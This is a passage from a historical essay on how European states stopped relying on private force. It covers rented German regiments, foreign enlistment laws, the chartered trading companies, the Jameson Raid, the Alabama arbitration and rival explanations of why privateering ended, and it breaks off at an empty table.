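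The evidence suggests that contractors both helped and obstructed the building of state armies, at different times. Wallenstein was a danger to the emperor by 1634. But when the war ended, Ferdinand III kept some of the regiments in service, and they became the core of the Habsburg standing army. France acquired an experienced army by taking over Bernard's. Rulers then spent a century or more reducing the colonels' independence. According to Younger's summary of Parrott's last chapter, states after 1650 bought goods and ships from private suppliers but depended on them less for ready-made regiments. Private investment in the officer corps lasted much longer. Louis XIV's nobles paid for their posts, and British officers bought and sold their commissions until 1871.

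### Regiments that rulers rented out

In the eighteenth century the contractor was often a ruler. Princes of small German states kept larger armies than they needed, rented regiments to richer governments, and used the income to finance their courts. Britain, their best customer, hired about 30,000 German soldiers for the American War of Independence. More than half came from Hesse-Kassel, which is why Americans called them all Hessians.

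The treaties resembled commercial leases. In its treaty of January 1776 with Brunswick, Britain agreed to pay 30 crowns for each man recruited and another 30 for each man killed, counting three wounded as one dead. If a Brunswick corps had lost 100 men killed and 300 wounded, its duke could have billed for 200 men, or 6,000 crowns. The soldiers fit the ordinary definition of a mercenary, but their prince made the bargain. They had no contract with Britain, and many had no choice about serving.

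A state that rented regiments from another state could hold that state's government to account. It ran less risk than the emperor had run with Wallenstein, because the Duke of Brunswick was not going to change sides and claim territory in America. The supplying prince ran a political risk, since he could hardly call himself neutral after sending troops to one side of a war.

The use of mercenaries declined after the French Revolution. Peterson (2016), in *The Future of Privatized Warfare*, a study from the U.S. Army's staff college, dates the end of their dominance to that period. France dismissed its Swiss regiments in 1792. Britain disbanded the King's German Legion, its largest foreign corps of the Napoleonic Wars, in 1816. By the 1850s, the kingdom of Naples and the pope were the main remaining employers of whole Swiss regiments. Governments increasingly filled their armies with their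 own citizens.

Britain made one more large attempt to hire foreign soldiers when it was short of men for the Crimean War. From 1854 it recruited about 16,000 Germans, Swiss and Italians, but none reached the fighting in time. Its agents also tried to recruit in the United States, where this was illegal, and in May 1856 the American government expelled the British minister over it. That same spring, Britain agreed in Paris to give up privateering while it still had thousands of foreign soldiers on its payroll.

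### Laws against enlisting abroad

In 1794 the US Congress made it a crime to enlist on American soil in a foreign army or navy, or to launch a military expedition from there against a country at peace with the United States. Britain passed its first Foreign Enlistment Act in 1819, after Spain complained about the thousands of British and Irish veterans going to South America to fight for Simón Bolívar.

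Parliament banned foreign military service only without a licence, so the government could still permit it. In 1835 ministers suspended the ban so that a British Legion of about 10,000 men could fight for Queen Isabella in Spain's civil war. The government thus used volunteers much as it had used privateers, choosing the side for which private men fought.

Parliament replaced its foreign enlistment law on August 9, 1870, three weeks after war broke out between France and Prussia. The *Foreign Enlistment Act 1870* made it an offense for a British subject anywhere in the world to join the forces of a foreign state at war with a country at peace with Britain, unless he had a royal license. A Londoner who joined the French army without a license in September 1870 therefore broke the law, though he could have joined legally in peacetime. The act also made it an offense for anyone on British territory,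 whatever his nationality, to recruit others for such a war, and for a ship's master to knowingly carry the recruits.

The act was much stricter about ships than the 1819 law it replaced. During the American Civil War, builders on the Mersey had exploited a gap in that law by delivering the Confederate cruiser *Alabama* unarmed, and she took on her guns elsewhere. The new act made it an offense merely to build a ship with reasonable cause to believe that a belligerent would use her, and it required a builder who supplied a belligerent to prove that he had not known. A minister could detain a suspect ship before any trial. If a ship built or armed in breach of the act made captures and the captor brought them into a British port, the Admiralty court could return them to their owners, the reverse of what a prize court would normally have done.

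Section 11 addressed private war itself, making it an offense for anyone on British territory to prepare or fit out a military expedition against a friendly state without a license, or to help anyone do so. The government could confiscate the ships and weapons, but the maximum prison sentence for any offense under the act was only two years.

Prosecutions for enlistment under Britain's Foreign Enlistment Act were very rare. When several thousand British volunteers went to fight in the Spanish Civil War, the government announced in January 1937 that the act applied, but nobody was convicted. The act was probably more useful for showing foreign governments that Britain disapproved of such enlistment.

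Switzerland had more to give up, because foreign service was a large business there. Cantons signed contracts, called capitulations, to supply regiments to foreign rulers in return for pay, pensions and trade privileges. The federal constitution of 1848 banned new capitulations, but the old ones still had years to run, which proved awkward. Dodis' *Mercenary Services*, a list of Swiss diplomatic documents, includes a February 1849 report on whether the federal government had the power to end the contracts and what doing so would cost the economy. It also lists an April protest against the Swiss troops serving the king of Naples, who was then fighting his rebellious subjects, and a May proposal that took their side.

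In 1859 the Swiss regiments in Naples mutinied, and the federal parliament made it an offense to join foreign units outside a country's national army without permission. Switzerland extended the ban to all unauthorized foreign service in 1927. According to the Swiss Federal Archives' *Swiss soldiers in foreign service*, enforcing the early bans was a central concern of the new state, yet as many as 40,000 Swiss have served in the French Foreign Legion since 1831. The pope's Swiss Guard is the only remaining official exception.

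Switzerland legislated against supplying regiments to foreign powers after most of those powers had stopped hiring them. France had recruited Swiss regiments again after Napoleon's fall but dismissed them for good in 1830. If the great powers had still wanted such regiments, a small federal state with uncertain control over its cantons would have had great difficulty stopping the trade.

### What the East India Companies were allowed to do

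Unlike hired soldiers, who fought on a ruler's orders, the great trading companies decided for themselves whom to fight. The Dutch parliament, the States General, chartered the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and gave it a monopoly on Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. There, the company could make treaties in the States General's name, build forts, and appoint governors, soldiers and judges.

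The English company acquired its powers more slowly. Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave it little more than a trade monopoly and the right to discipline its members. Charles II's charter of 1661 added the power to send warships and soldiers to its settlements and to make peace or war with non-Christian rulers. The restriction to non-Christian rulers mattered in London because it kept the company from starting wars with other European kingdoms. Later charters let it coin money and apply martial law.

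Philip Stern's *The Company-State* (2011) shows that in the seventeenth century the English company already collected taxes, held courts and governed towns such as Madras and Bombay, and regarded itself as a political body with rights of its own. It also fought a war against the Mughal Empire from 1686 to 1690, but lost and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. Stern's account challenges the older view that the company was a trader that became a government by accident after its victory at Plassey in Bengal in 1757.

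In *Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman use Stern's term "company-state" for such chartered firms and explain their rise mainly by money. According to the Asian Review of Books' summary of the argument, Spain could pay for an empire with American silver and Portugal with its early hold on spices, while the poorer states of northern Europe had to rely on private capital. The monopoly compensated investors for the risk, and the right to use force protected the monopoly. Companies could also bow to Asian rulers in ways that would have embarrassed a king's ambassador. The Mughals could have expelled the English at any time before the mid-eighteenth century but let them stay because the trade was useful.

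On this account, the company's conquests came more from Mughal decline than from European strength. In 1765 the emperor granted the company the right to collect the land revenue of Bengal, a province of perhaps 20 million people or more. The company could now pay its soldiers from taxes, whereas Wallenstein had extracted the money by threats. Its army grew from a few thousand men in the 1750s to about 200,000 by 1803 (some estimates say 260,000), larger than the regular British army of the time. On the eve of the rebellion of 1857 it probably had more than 250,000 soldiers, the great majority of them Indian.

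### How Parliament took over the English company

Parliament took control of the English company in steps, usually when the company needed something. The company's charter ran for fixed terms, and from 1793 each term lasted twenty years, so its directors had to return to Parliament and bargain for renewal. The company also ran short of cash. In 1772, after famine had ruined Bengal and the company had paid too much in dividends, it asked the government for a loan. In return it had to accept, among other terms, the Regulating Act of 1773.

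| Act | What Parliament changed | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Named a governor-general and council in Bengal, who could restrain the other settlements from starting wars; made the directors show ministers their correspondence | Trade monopoly, army, revenue and most appointments |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, led by ministers, to direct civil, military and revenue policy | The same, under ministers' orders |
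| 1813 | Opened trade with India to all British merchants; declared the Crown sovereign over the company's territory | Monopoly of tea and of trade with China; army and government |
| 1833 | Ended the company's trading altogether | Army and government, as an agent of the Crown, with a dividend paid from Indian taxes |
| 1858 | Transferred the territory, the army and the government to the Crown | Its stock, until it was dissolved in 1874 |

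In the act of 1784, Parliament declared schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation", and barred the governor-general from starting a war without orders from London unless an attack was under way or in preparation. Letters took about six months each way, so a governor-general who wanted a war could claim such a threat and act before London could respond. Richard Wellesley, who held the post from 1798 to 1805, fought Mysore and the Marathas and greatly enlarged the company's territory.

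Ministers in London could also use the company's army themselves. Sir John Hobhouse, who led the Board of Control in 1838, later told a parliamentary committee that he had ordered the invasion of Afghanistan without the directors' involvement. By then, in Thomson's terms, the state decided on the use of force, while private shareholders still nominally owned the means. The act of 1858, passed after the great rebellion that began among the company's Indian troops, transferred ownership to the Crown. Thousands of the company's European soldiers protested that the government could not transfer them to the Queen's service like livestock, and about 10,000 took their discharge.

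The Dutch East India Company ended in bankruptcy. War with Britain from 1780 to 1784 cut off its shipping, the new Dutch republic took over its debts and possessions in 1796, and its charter lapsed at the end of 1799. The Hudson's Bay Company sold its territory to Canada in 1869–1870 and continued as a retailer.

Phillips and Sharman connect these endings to changes in Europe. Military costs rose faster than trading profits, states became able to govern distant territory themselves, and people came to think of government and business as separate activities that one body should not combine. The British case supports the last point fairly well, since Parliament ended the company's trade a generation before it removed the company's army. The rebellion does more to explain the timing in 1858. Without it, the company might have gone on governing under the Board of Control for some time, because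 that arrangement already gave ministers most of what they wanted.

### The British South Africa Company

A generation later, European governments chartered companies again, this time mostly in Africa and the Pacific. As before, they did so to save money, since ministers wanted territory but treasury officials did not want to pay for it. Germany's East Africa company lost control of the coast to an uprising in 1888, and the German government took over within three years. Britain bought out its East Africa company in 1895 and its Niger company in 1900.

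The British South Africa Company outlasted these three. Cecil Rhodes, who had made a fortune in diamonds and gold and became prime minister of the Cape Colony in 1890, founded it. Its 1889 charter was narrower than the older ones. Under it, the company could acquire territory by agreement with African rulers and maintain a police force, but the colonial secretary in London could overrule it. In practice, the police served as an army. In 1893 they invaded the Ndebele kingdom with Maxim guns, and the company took the country, which settlers called Rhodesia.

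### The Jameson Raid

The Transvaal, a republic of Dutch-speaking Boers under President Paul Kruger, lay south of Rhodesia. Prospectors found gold there in 1886, and tens of thousands of foreigners, mostly British, came to work the mines. They complained that Kruger's government taxed them heavily and denied them the vote. Rhodes wanted the Transvaal inside a British federation of South Africa, and in 1895 he planned to overthrow its government. Under the plan, the foreigners in Johannesburg would rise and seize the state arsenal, and a column of company police would ride in from the border on the pretext of restoring order.

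Rhodes could do this because he had men as head of the company, money as a mine owner, and influence over the railways and officials as prime minister of the Cape. The Colonial Office had long been discussing a transfer of land in neighboring Bechuanaland to the company, and in the autumn of 1895 it gave the company a strip along the Transvaal border, officially to protect a railway. Leander Starr Jameson, a doctor who administered Rhodesia for the company, assembled about 600 men there, at Pitsani, with at least eight Maxim guns. He carried a letter from the Johannesburg leaders appealing for help for endangered women and children. A committee of the Cape parliament later found that the plotters had obtained the letter four weeks before its supposed date, according to extracts in The Spectator.

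The Johannesburg rising never happened. Its leaders disagreed about whether they were fighting for a reformed republic or for the British flag, and they sent messages asking Jameson to wait. Jameson had 600 restless men and thought his arrival would settle the matter. On December 28 he telegraphed Rhodes that he would leave the next evening unless he heard otherwise, and on December 29 that he was leaving that night. The first telegram was delayed and arrived with the second. By the time Rhodes's side could have answered, Jameson's men had cut the wire to the Cape.

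They had orders to cut the wire to Pretoria, the Transvaal capital, as well, but they cut a fence by mistake. Kruger's government therefore knew about the column almost from the start, and Boer horsemen followed it. On January 1, 1896, the raiders found the road to Johannesburg blocked at Krugersdorp, attacked, and failed to break through. They tried to ride around the position in the dark. The next morning a larger force with artillery was waiting at Doornkop, and Jameson surrendered. Eighteen of his men and four Boers had died.

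The news infuriated Kaiser Wilhelm II. He approved plans to send a cruiser to Delagoa Bay, the nearest harbor, in Portuguese territory, and to land fifty marines and march them to Pretoria to protect Germans there, but the marines never went. On January 3 he sent Kruger a telegram congratulating him on repelling the raiders without appealing to friendly powers, which implied that Germany would have helped. The British public, which might otherwise have been ashamed of the raid, was furious with the Kaiser instead. The Admiralty formed a special squadron of warships, and London society treated Jameson as a hero.

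Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, had disowned the raid while it was still in progress. He ordered the British high commissioner in Cape Town to repudiate Jameson publicly and told British colonists not to help. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in July 1897 that this proved he had not been in the plot, because he had acted alone, against advice to wait, when the raid might still have succeeded.

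Telegrams that Rhodes's agents had sent from London to the Cape implied that the Colonial Office knew about the plan. Chamberlain admitted that they gave this impression, but said his officials had been discussing land in Bechuanaland and had missed any hints the agents dropped. Rhodes's solicitor refused to give the parliamentary committee the remaining telegrams, and the committee reported without them. Chamberlain's prompt repudiation shows that he did not want an invasion without a rising, but he could still have known about the plan, since a minister hoping for a successful rising would have had the same reason to disown Jameson when none occurred. He conceded that a revolution had been "a matter in our minds for a considerable period", and many historians think he knew why the men were on the border. The arrangement let him benefit from private force while disclaiming responsibility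 for it.

The two inquiries differed in emphasis on who decided to launch the raid. The Cape committee concluded that Rhodes "directed and controlled the combination" of companies that made it possible. *The Raid Enquiry*, a United Press Association dispatch of July 1897, reports that the British committee found that Jameson had crossed the border without Rhodes's direct sanction, but that Rhodes bore a heavy responsibility and had deceived the high commissioner, his own cabinet and his fellow directors. The findings are compatible, because Rhodes built the means for a private war and his subordinate Jameson, whom he could no longer reach by telegraph, started it.

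### Punishments and the fate of the company

Kruger handed Jameson and his officers to Britain for trial. In July 1896 a London jury convicted them under section 11 of the Foreign Enlistment Act, and the court sentenced Jameson to fifteen months in prison and his second-in-command to ten. Jameson left prison early because of illness and became prime minister of the Cape Colony in 1904. A court in Pretoria sentenced the four main leaders of the Johannesburg conspiracy to death, but Kruger released them after they paid heavy fines.

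Rhodes resigned as prime minister and as a director of the company, and his partner Alfred Beit also resigned from the board. Nobody prosecuted either of them. In the 1897 debate the Liberal member Philip Stanhope objected that the courts had punished the men Rhodes used but not Rhodes himself, and he asked why Rhodes was still a member of the Privy Council, the Crown's honorary body of advisers. Chamberlain replied that Rhodes had made "one gigantic mistake" and had already lost his position and reputation. He also warned that a vindictive vote could turn opinion in South Africa against Britain. Stanhope's motion failed, and Rhodes was back on the company's board in 1898.

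Stanhope divided the company's directors into "the ornamental and the detrimental". The ornamental directors were dukes and other men of rank whom the government had wanted on the board to look after the national interest, but they had signed their authority over to Rhodes. The detrimental directors had known about the raid. In February 1896 the opposition leader, Sir William Harcourt, had described the underlying problem as "limited liability for themselves" and "unlimited liability for us". If a company lost a private war, its shareholders lost at most their stake, while Britain might have to fight Germany.

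The government dealt with the danger by taking over the company's armed force. Chamberlain told the Commons that imperial officers had controlled the force since the raid. He kept the charter because he expected the Treasury to refuse to pay to develop Rhodesia if it became a Crown colony. Ministers had originally granted the charter for the same reason.

The raid had drawn many of the police out of Rhodesia, which gave Africans there an opportunity to revolt. The Ndebele rose against the company in March 1896, and the Shona soon followed. The fighting lasted until late 1897, and imperial troops had to help suppress the revolts. The Transvaal demanded damages that included £1 million for moral and intellectual injury, and it armed itself heavily. The raid contributed to the war that Britain fought against the Boers from 1899 to 1902. The company governed Rhodesia until 1923–1924, when the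 settlers in the south gained self-government and the Colonial Office took over the north.

### Three histories on one timeline

The governments that abolished privateering in 1856 were still using foreign troops and armed companies, and Britain chartered a new company with its own police in 1889. States gave up privateers through a treaty that others could join, but they stopped hiring foreign regiments mostly because they no longer wanted them. They also passed criminal laws to keep their own subjects out of other countries' wars. They took over the companies' armies and territories, sometimes after a bankruptcy or a revolt. The table combines the main dates.

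| Date | Ships | Soldiers | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1649 | | The Habsburgs keep contractors' regiments as a standing army | |
| 1773–1784 | | Britain rents about 30,000 German soldiers for the American war | Parliament gains control over the English company's wars |
| 1792–1799 | | France dismisses its Swiss regiments; the United States bans foreign enlistment on its soil | The Dutch company goes bankrupt and its charter lapses |
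| 1812–1819 | The United States and Britain license privateers against each other for the last time | Britain disbands its German Legion and passes its first Foreign Enlistment Act | Parliament opens the Indian trade |
| 1833 | | | The English company stops trading |
| 1848–1859 | Declaration of Paris (1856) | Switzerland bans new contracts, then unauthorized enlistment; Britain recruits its last large foreign corps | The Crown takes over the English company's army and territory (1858) |
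| 1870–1871 | Prussia plans a volunteer fleet under naval command | Britain tightens its enlistment law and ends the sale of officers' commissions | Canada takes over the Hudson's Bay Company's land |
| 1889–1896 | | A London court convicts Jameson under the enlistment law | Britain charters the South Africa company, then takes control of its armed force |
| 1907–1909 | Hague rules on converted merchant ships; Spain and Mexico join the Declaration | | |
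| 1923–1927 | | Switzerland bans all unauthorized foreign service | The South Africa company gives up government |

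## The explanation from unwanted wars

Privateers, rented regiments and armed companies went out of use at different times and for different immediate reasons. Janice Thomson thinks this is because no government planned the change as a whole. Her book *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) argues that rulers licensed private force because it was cheap and because they could disown it when it went wrong. But the people they licensed pursued their own ends and drew the rulers into disputes. Other governments then refused to accept the denials and insisted that each state answer for force launched from its territory, which gave rulers a strong reason to control it.

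On this account, governments adopted the new controls under pressure from other rulers, while citizens mostly resisted them. No leading power imposed the controls. Each government was trying to settle an immediate dispute, and the state monopoly on external violence resulted from many such settlements.

### Cheap power and a ready excuse

Medieval knights owed their king about forty days of service a year and did not have to fight abroad, so a king who wanted an overseas war needed other men. Later rulers were short of revenue, and licensing private ventures cost them little. Elizabeth I invested in Francis Drake's raids on the Spanish colonies, and by Thomson's figures, the raid on Peru repaid his backers, including her, 47 times over.

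A private venture also gave the ruler an excuse. Thomson calls this plausible deniability and dates its invention to the early seventeenth century, when James I was considering a colony in Virginia, on land that Spain claimed. His advisers pointed out that if Spain complained, he could blame the London company. If the colony failed, it was "but the attempt of private gentlemen" and the state lost nothing. If it succeeded, the colonists were his subjects and would offer him their gains.

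The capture of Hormuz, a Portuguese stronghold at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, shows how a king could profit from such an arrangement. In 1621 the shah of Persia asked the English East India Company to help him take it. The company agreed in return for half the spoils and half the customs duties, although England and Portugal were at peace. After the fortress fell, the English government had to decide whether the company had committed piracy. The company paid the king and the lord high admiral £10,000 each as their legal share of the prizes, and the government let it take over the Persian trade.

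### Licensed men with aims of their own

Rulers had little control over the men they licensed. According to Thomson, every rule that made a privateer or a company easier to control also made the venture less profitable, so fewer people would take the risk, and governments that wanted results kept the rules loose.

After England took Jamaica from Spain in 1655, the island's governors defended it by issuing letters of marque to buccaneers, raiders who lived off Spanish shipping in the Caribbean. In 1670 Spain recognized English rule in Jamaica in return for England's promise to restrain the raids. Henry Morgan sacked Panama soon afterward. The English called him a privateer, and the Spanish called him a pirate. When the news reached Europe, the English government arrested Jamaica's governor and called Morgan home to answer for his offenses, but it punished neither man. The governor returned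 to Jamaica as chief justice. Morgan received a knighthood and became the island's lieutenant governor and a judge of its admiralty court.

Privateering could lead to piracy once a war ended. The War of the Spanish Succession (1701–1713) left thousands of sailors with up to ten years' experience of raiding and often no other trade. By 1716 pirates had a base in the Bahamas with about 2,000 people. In 1718 Britain sent a governor, Woodes Rogers, who had only a hundred soldiers and relied mostly on pardons. War with Spain broke out soon after he arrived, and the Crown offered the pirates another amnesty and enlisted them as privateers. Thomson sees this as a cycle of privateering and piracy that governments kept restarting.

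The trading companies' wars sometimes continued after their governments made peace. After the Dutch Republic and Portugal ratified a truce in 1641, the Dutch East India Company kept attacking the Portuguese in Asia for another year. In 1644 its directors told the Dutch parliament that the places the company had captured were private property, which it could sell to anyone, even the king of Spain, with whom the republic was then at war.

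### Other governments refuse the excuse

Victims of private force often could not reach the men responsible, so they retaliated against people they could reach. When English pirates captured one of the Mughal emperor's ships in the 1690s, he seized East India Company property, imprisoned fifty of its employees, and declared Europeans who traded with India responsible for the safety of his ships. After a British privateer attacked a Prussian subject's ship, Frederick the Great seized money that English lenders had lent him, known as the Silesian loan, and compensated the injured merchants out of the interest.

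In Thomson's account, the decisive disputes concerned neutrality. In 1793 France was at war with Britain, and the French minister to the United States, Edmond-Charles Genêt, began recruiting Americans in Charleston to man privateers against British ships. Britain protested. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, told the French that foreign governments could not grant military commissions on American soil without infringing American sovereignty. He also accepted that the United States owed Britain compensation for three ships the privateers had already taken.

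The American public was less willing. A federal grand jury indicted Gideon Henfield, an American who had served on one of the French privateers, and two Supreme Court justices and a federal judge found that he had committed an offense. The trial jury acquitted him, and the popular press applauded it for defending the right of free men to fight for liberty. President Washington was concerned enough to consider calling a special session of Congress. The 1794 law against foreign enlistment gave his government the statute it had lacked. Henfield's case fits Thomson's argument well, because London demanded control and Americans resisted it.

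A generation later, Britain was the neutral country. When Parliament debated the Foreign Enlistment Act, which it passed in 1819, some members thought that Britain could let both sides in the South American wars recruit and still be neutral. Lord Bathurst answered in the Lords by imagining a revolt in Britain's own colonies in which France let both sides hire its officers, but the rebels were so popular in France that nobody would serve the British. He said that no British government would call that neutrality.

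Other states followed. At most three had permanent laws of this kind in 1800, and by 1938 forty-nine had passed one. The laws banned recruiting, enlisting or both.

Thomson then finds that the fear of being dragged into wars explains this spread poorly. Only two of the twenty Latin American states passed their laws during a war in the region, and three more did so within a year or two of one. She concludes that many governments instead wanted the laws because the duties of a neutral gave them grounds to claim sole authority over their citizens' military service and to stop citizens from raising armies of their own. The test is rather harsh, because apart from the world wars she counts only wars in the Americas, so a law passed with a European war in mind would look unconnected to any war. Even so, the fear of unwanted wars explains the first laws better than the later ones.

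### The *Alabama* claims

In 1861 James Bulloch, a Confederate agent, ordered a steamship, known at the yard as No. 290, from the Laird shipyard on the Mersey, opposite Liverpool. The American consul in Liverpool collected sworn statements about her real purpose, and Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, passed them to the British government in the summer of 1862. Officials sent the papers to a government lawyer who had fallen ill, and several days went by. On July 29 the government's lawyers advised it to detain the ship, but she had left that morning with guests aboard, supposedly on a trial run.

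The ship became the Confederate cruiser *Alabama* near Terceira, in the Azores, where two supply ships from Britain brought her guns. Her captain was a Confederate naval officer, and much of her crew was British. She captured and destroyed about seventy American ships. In June 1864 the American minister in France telegraphed the captain of the U.S. Navy's *Kearsarge* that the *Alabama* was in the harbor at Cherbourg, and the *Kearsarge* sank her when she came out.

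The *Alabama* was a Confederate navy warship, not a privateer. The private actors were her British builders and suppliers, and the Americans held the British government responsible for what they did. The British replied that nobody had armed the ship until she was outside British waters. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy, the Americans at one point demanded $2 billion or the cession of Canada.

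In the Treaty of Washington of May 1871, the two governments agreed to submit the dispute to five arbitrators, who would apply three rules. A neutral government had to use "due diligence" to stop anyone in its territory from fitting out or arming a ship that the government had reason to think would make war on a friendly state, and to stop such a ship from leaving. It could not let either side use its ports as a naval base or as a place to renew military supplies or recruit men. It also had to use due diligence to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from breaking these rules. Britain declared in the treaty that the rules had not been law in 1862, but agreed that the arbitrators should judge its conduct as though it had promised to follow them. Law360 Canada's *Modern international arbitration* observes that this effectively conceded liability before the hearings began.

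The tribunal met in Geneva's city hall, in the room where delegates had concluded the first Geneva Convention in 1864. According to the Library of Congress' *The Alabama Arbitration Geneva 1872* (2023), both sides submitted their cases on the same day, each submitted a further document four months later, and both circulated copies widely to win public support. Italy, Switzerland and Brazil appointed the neutral arbitrators. Britain appointed its lord chief justice, Sir Alexander Cockburn, and the United States appointed Adams, who had complained about the ship throughout the war.

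In *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)*, issued on September 14, 1872, the arbitrators considered the Confederate ships one at a time and ruled against Britain on three of them and their tenders.

| Ship | Votes against Britain | Britain's failure |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | 5 of 5 | Ordered her detention too late, pursued her badly, then admitted her freely to colonial ports |
| *Florida* | 4 of 5 | Ignored warnings while Liverpool builders worked on her; let her take on men, supplies and arms in the Bahamas |
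| *Shenandoah* | 3 of 5, and only for her conduct after she left Melbourne in February 1865 | Let her secretly recruit men in Melbourne |

The tribunal found that Britain owed nothing for six other ships, and it set aside the claims over five more, including the privateer *Jefferson Davis*, for lack of evidence. It awarded the United States $15.5 million in gold. It voted three to two against making Britain pay for the American navy's pursuit of the cruisers, and unanimously against compensation for future earnings. Cockburn agreed, for his own reasons, that Britain was at fault over the *Alabama*, but he refused to sign the award.

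Governments learned more from the arbitrators' reasoning than from the sum. Britain had pleaded that its law gave it too little power to stop the ship, but the arbitrators held that a government could not excuse itself by "the insufficiency of the legal means of action which it possessed". A state with a weak statute therefore had to strengthen it or pay. A British court in the Bahamas had cleared the *Florida*, but the arbitrators held that this did not release Britain. The naval commissions that the Confederacy later gave the ships did not excuse Britain, because they could not undo a breach of neutrality already committed. The arbitrators also held that a neutral had to take care in proportion to the danger its failure would create for the country at war.

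The arbitrators held Britain liable for failing to prevent harm, but did not treat the *Alabama* as a British ship (modern law likewise attributes private acts to a state only in limited cases, such as when the state directed them). Liability for failing to prevent harm made denial much less useful, because Britain could lose even if a minister proved that he had known nothing of the Confederate contract, if he ought to have found out. British taxpayers paid for the damage, and the shipbuilders kept their fee.

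Parliament tightened its enlistment law in 1870, partly because of the *Alabama*, before any tribunal had ruled on the American claim. A Hague convention of 1907 on neutral duties at sea later softened the standard, requiring a government to use only "the means at its disposal".

### Why the nineteenth century?

The main objection to Thomson's account is that rulers had known about these consequences for centuries. James I had Sir Walter Raleigh executed in 1618 after the Spanish ambassador protested against his raids. The Mughal emperor and Frederick the Great both made the English pay for private attacks. Yet Britain kept issuing commissions, and in 1744 the king offered pardons to criminals who would serve on privateers. When insurers' losses mounted in 1758, the government set a minimum size for privateers and demanded proper security, which removed the little fishing boats that had been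 hardest to control. Thomson herself says that such protests produced only tighter rules. She also says that rulers' preferences stayed the same while their knowledge of the consequences improved, but they already knew most of what they needed to by 1618.

A ruler who licenses private force weighs his expected gain against the damage a quarrel would do, multiplied by the chance that another state will hold him responsible. If the damage and the chance had stayed the same since Raleigh's time, they could not explain why rulers stopped licensing it in the nineteenth century.

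The best reply is that the chance of an unwanted war rose as states came to expect more of neutrals. In his 1625 book on the law of war, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius asked little more of neutrals than that they not help the unjust side. For a long time afterward, neutrality mostly meant staying out of the fighting. In 1788 Denmark gave Russia military help against Sweden, as a treaty required, but declared itself still on friendly terms with Sweden. The Swedes objected, but no other government supported them. Five years later the United States accepted that it owed Britain compensation for ships captured by privateers operating from American ports. By 1871 Britain had accepted three written rules on what a neutral must prevent.

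The same governments made these demands in some disputes and faced them in others. Britain complained about American privateersmen in 1793 but had to answer for its own veterans in 1818. The United States had to answer for its citizens in the first dispute and demanded payment from Britain in the third. A government that expected to be at war in one decade and neutral in the next could not easily reject a rule it had recently relied on.

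Firmer control at home also made it harder for governments to deny responsibility. Once a government could police its ports and try its subjects, its claim that it could not stop a few shipbuilders became hard to believe. Thomson argues that a state could not claim a monopoly on force inside its territory and also disclaim responsibility for force launched from it.

This reply largely works for soldiers and warships leaving neutral countries. The dates fit, and the records show governments changing their laws under foreign pressure. The reply is weaker as a general explanation, partly because it is somewhat circular. The duty to answer for private force is half of the state monopoly on external violence, so "firmer sovereignty" cannot explain the monopoly without a separate account of why sovereignty became firmer. The change in neutrality is less open to this criticism because it grew out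 of particular wars and complaints.

The explanation from unwanted wars only partly fits the trading companies. The Jameson Raid is a good example of private force nearly causing a war that ministers did not want, but bankruptcy ended the Dutch company and a rebellion in India ended the English company's rule. Mabee and other critics would add that changes in trade had made private force less useful.

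Privateering fits this explanation worst, although it is the one practice that states abolished by treaty. A letter of marque was a public document, so a government at war could not deny responsibility for its privateers. The three main disputes over neutrality also concerned private men helping in someone else's war, whereas the Declaration of Paris stopped governments from licensing captains for their own wars. Thomson writes that the diplomats of 1856 knew precisely what they wanted, and that centuries of protest from neutrals, friendly states and insurers had achieved little until Britain, the strongest naval power, decided that privateers were a problem.

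## The explanation from great-power rivalry

In the 1850s Britain had the world's strongest navy and largest merchant fleet, so it had more to lose from enemy privateers than any other country and less need for privateers of its own. The historian Jan Martin Lemnitzer thinks this is why privateering ended. His book *Power, Law and the End of Privateering* (2014) describes the Declaration of Paris as an "aggressive and successful British move" against the United States.

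Hattendorf (2015), reviewing the book *Power, Law, and the End of Privateering*, explains that most countries had largely forgotten privateering by then. The United States had a small navy, but its merchant fleet rivaled Britain's, and its shipowners could easily turn merchant ships into privateers to attack British trade on every ocean. War between the two countries was a real possibility, so British statesmen wanted to abolish privateering before one began.

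### The concessions of 1854

When Britain and France went to war with Russia in March 1854, the Russian fleet was no match for theirs. The greater danger to their trade was that foreigners might sail under Russian letters of marque, and Americans had the ships, sailors and experience to do so. The allies also had to consider how neutral countries would react if both navies continued their traditional kinds of seizure. According to *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, they even risked driving the United States into an alliance with Russia. These risks prompted the allies' 1854 promises on neutral trade and privateering.

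William Marcy, secretary of state under President Franklin Pierce, tried to make these promises about neutral trade permanent. The United States had wanted neutral flags to protect enemy goods since it drafted its first model treaty in 1776. In 1854 Marcy offered other governments a treaty containing only the two rules on neutral ships and neutral goods. Russia signed in July. Prussia liked the treaty but wanted to add a ban on privateering, and Pierce refused. He told Congress in December that the United States would give up privateers if the European powers also stopped their warships from seizing private property at sea.

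In the chapter *Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us*, Lemnitzer (2014) sees the American campaign as an attempt to split the Anglo-French alliance. France would have given up little by accepting Marcy's rules, because French practice already spared enemy goods on neutral ships. Britain would have had to abandon a right it had claimed for centuries or see its ally side with the Americans.

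### The package deal of 1856

Early in 1856 a war between Britain and the United States looked imminent. They were quarreling over Central America and over Britain's illegal recruiting on American soil. Letters of marque would have been a pillar of the American war effort, Lemnitzer writes, and this persuaded the British government to consider a bargain. It would grant neutral rights permanently, as Marcy wanted, if the treaty also bound the United States to a ban on privateering. ("Brother Jonathan" was a nickname for the United States, and the trap in the chapter's title was presumably Marcy's campaign.)

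The British told the French government what they were considering. France then proposed a treaty among all the powers at the congress in Paris, which was already meeting to end the Crimean War. The French foreign minister, Alexandre Walewski, presided, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Clarendon, attended. The diplomats worked from a French draft.

The French proposal made it harder for the Americans to refuse. If Britain had offered the bargain to Washington alone, the Americans could have declined it and gone on collecting treaties on neutral rights from other governments. The Declaration removed that option because governments had to accept it whole. According to *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, the intention was to isolate the Americans and then force them to accept abolition.

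The table shows what each side exchanged, with the United States as it would have stood if it had joined.

| Country | What it gave up | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
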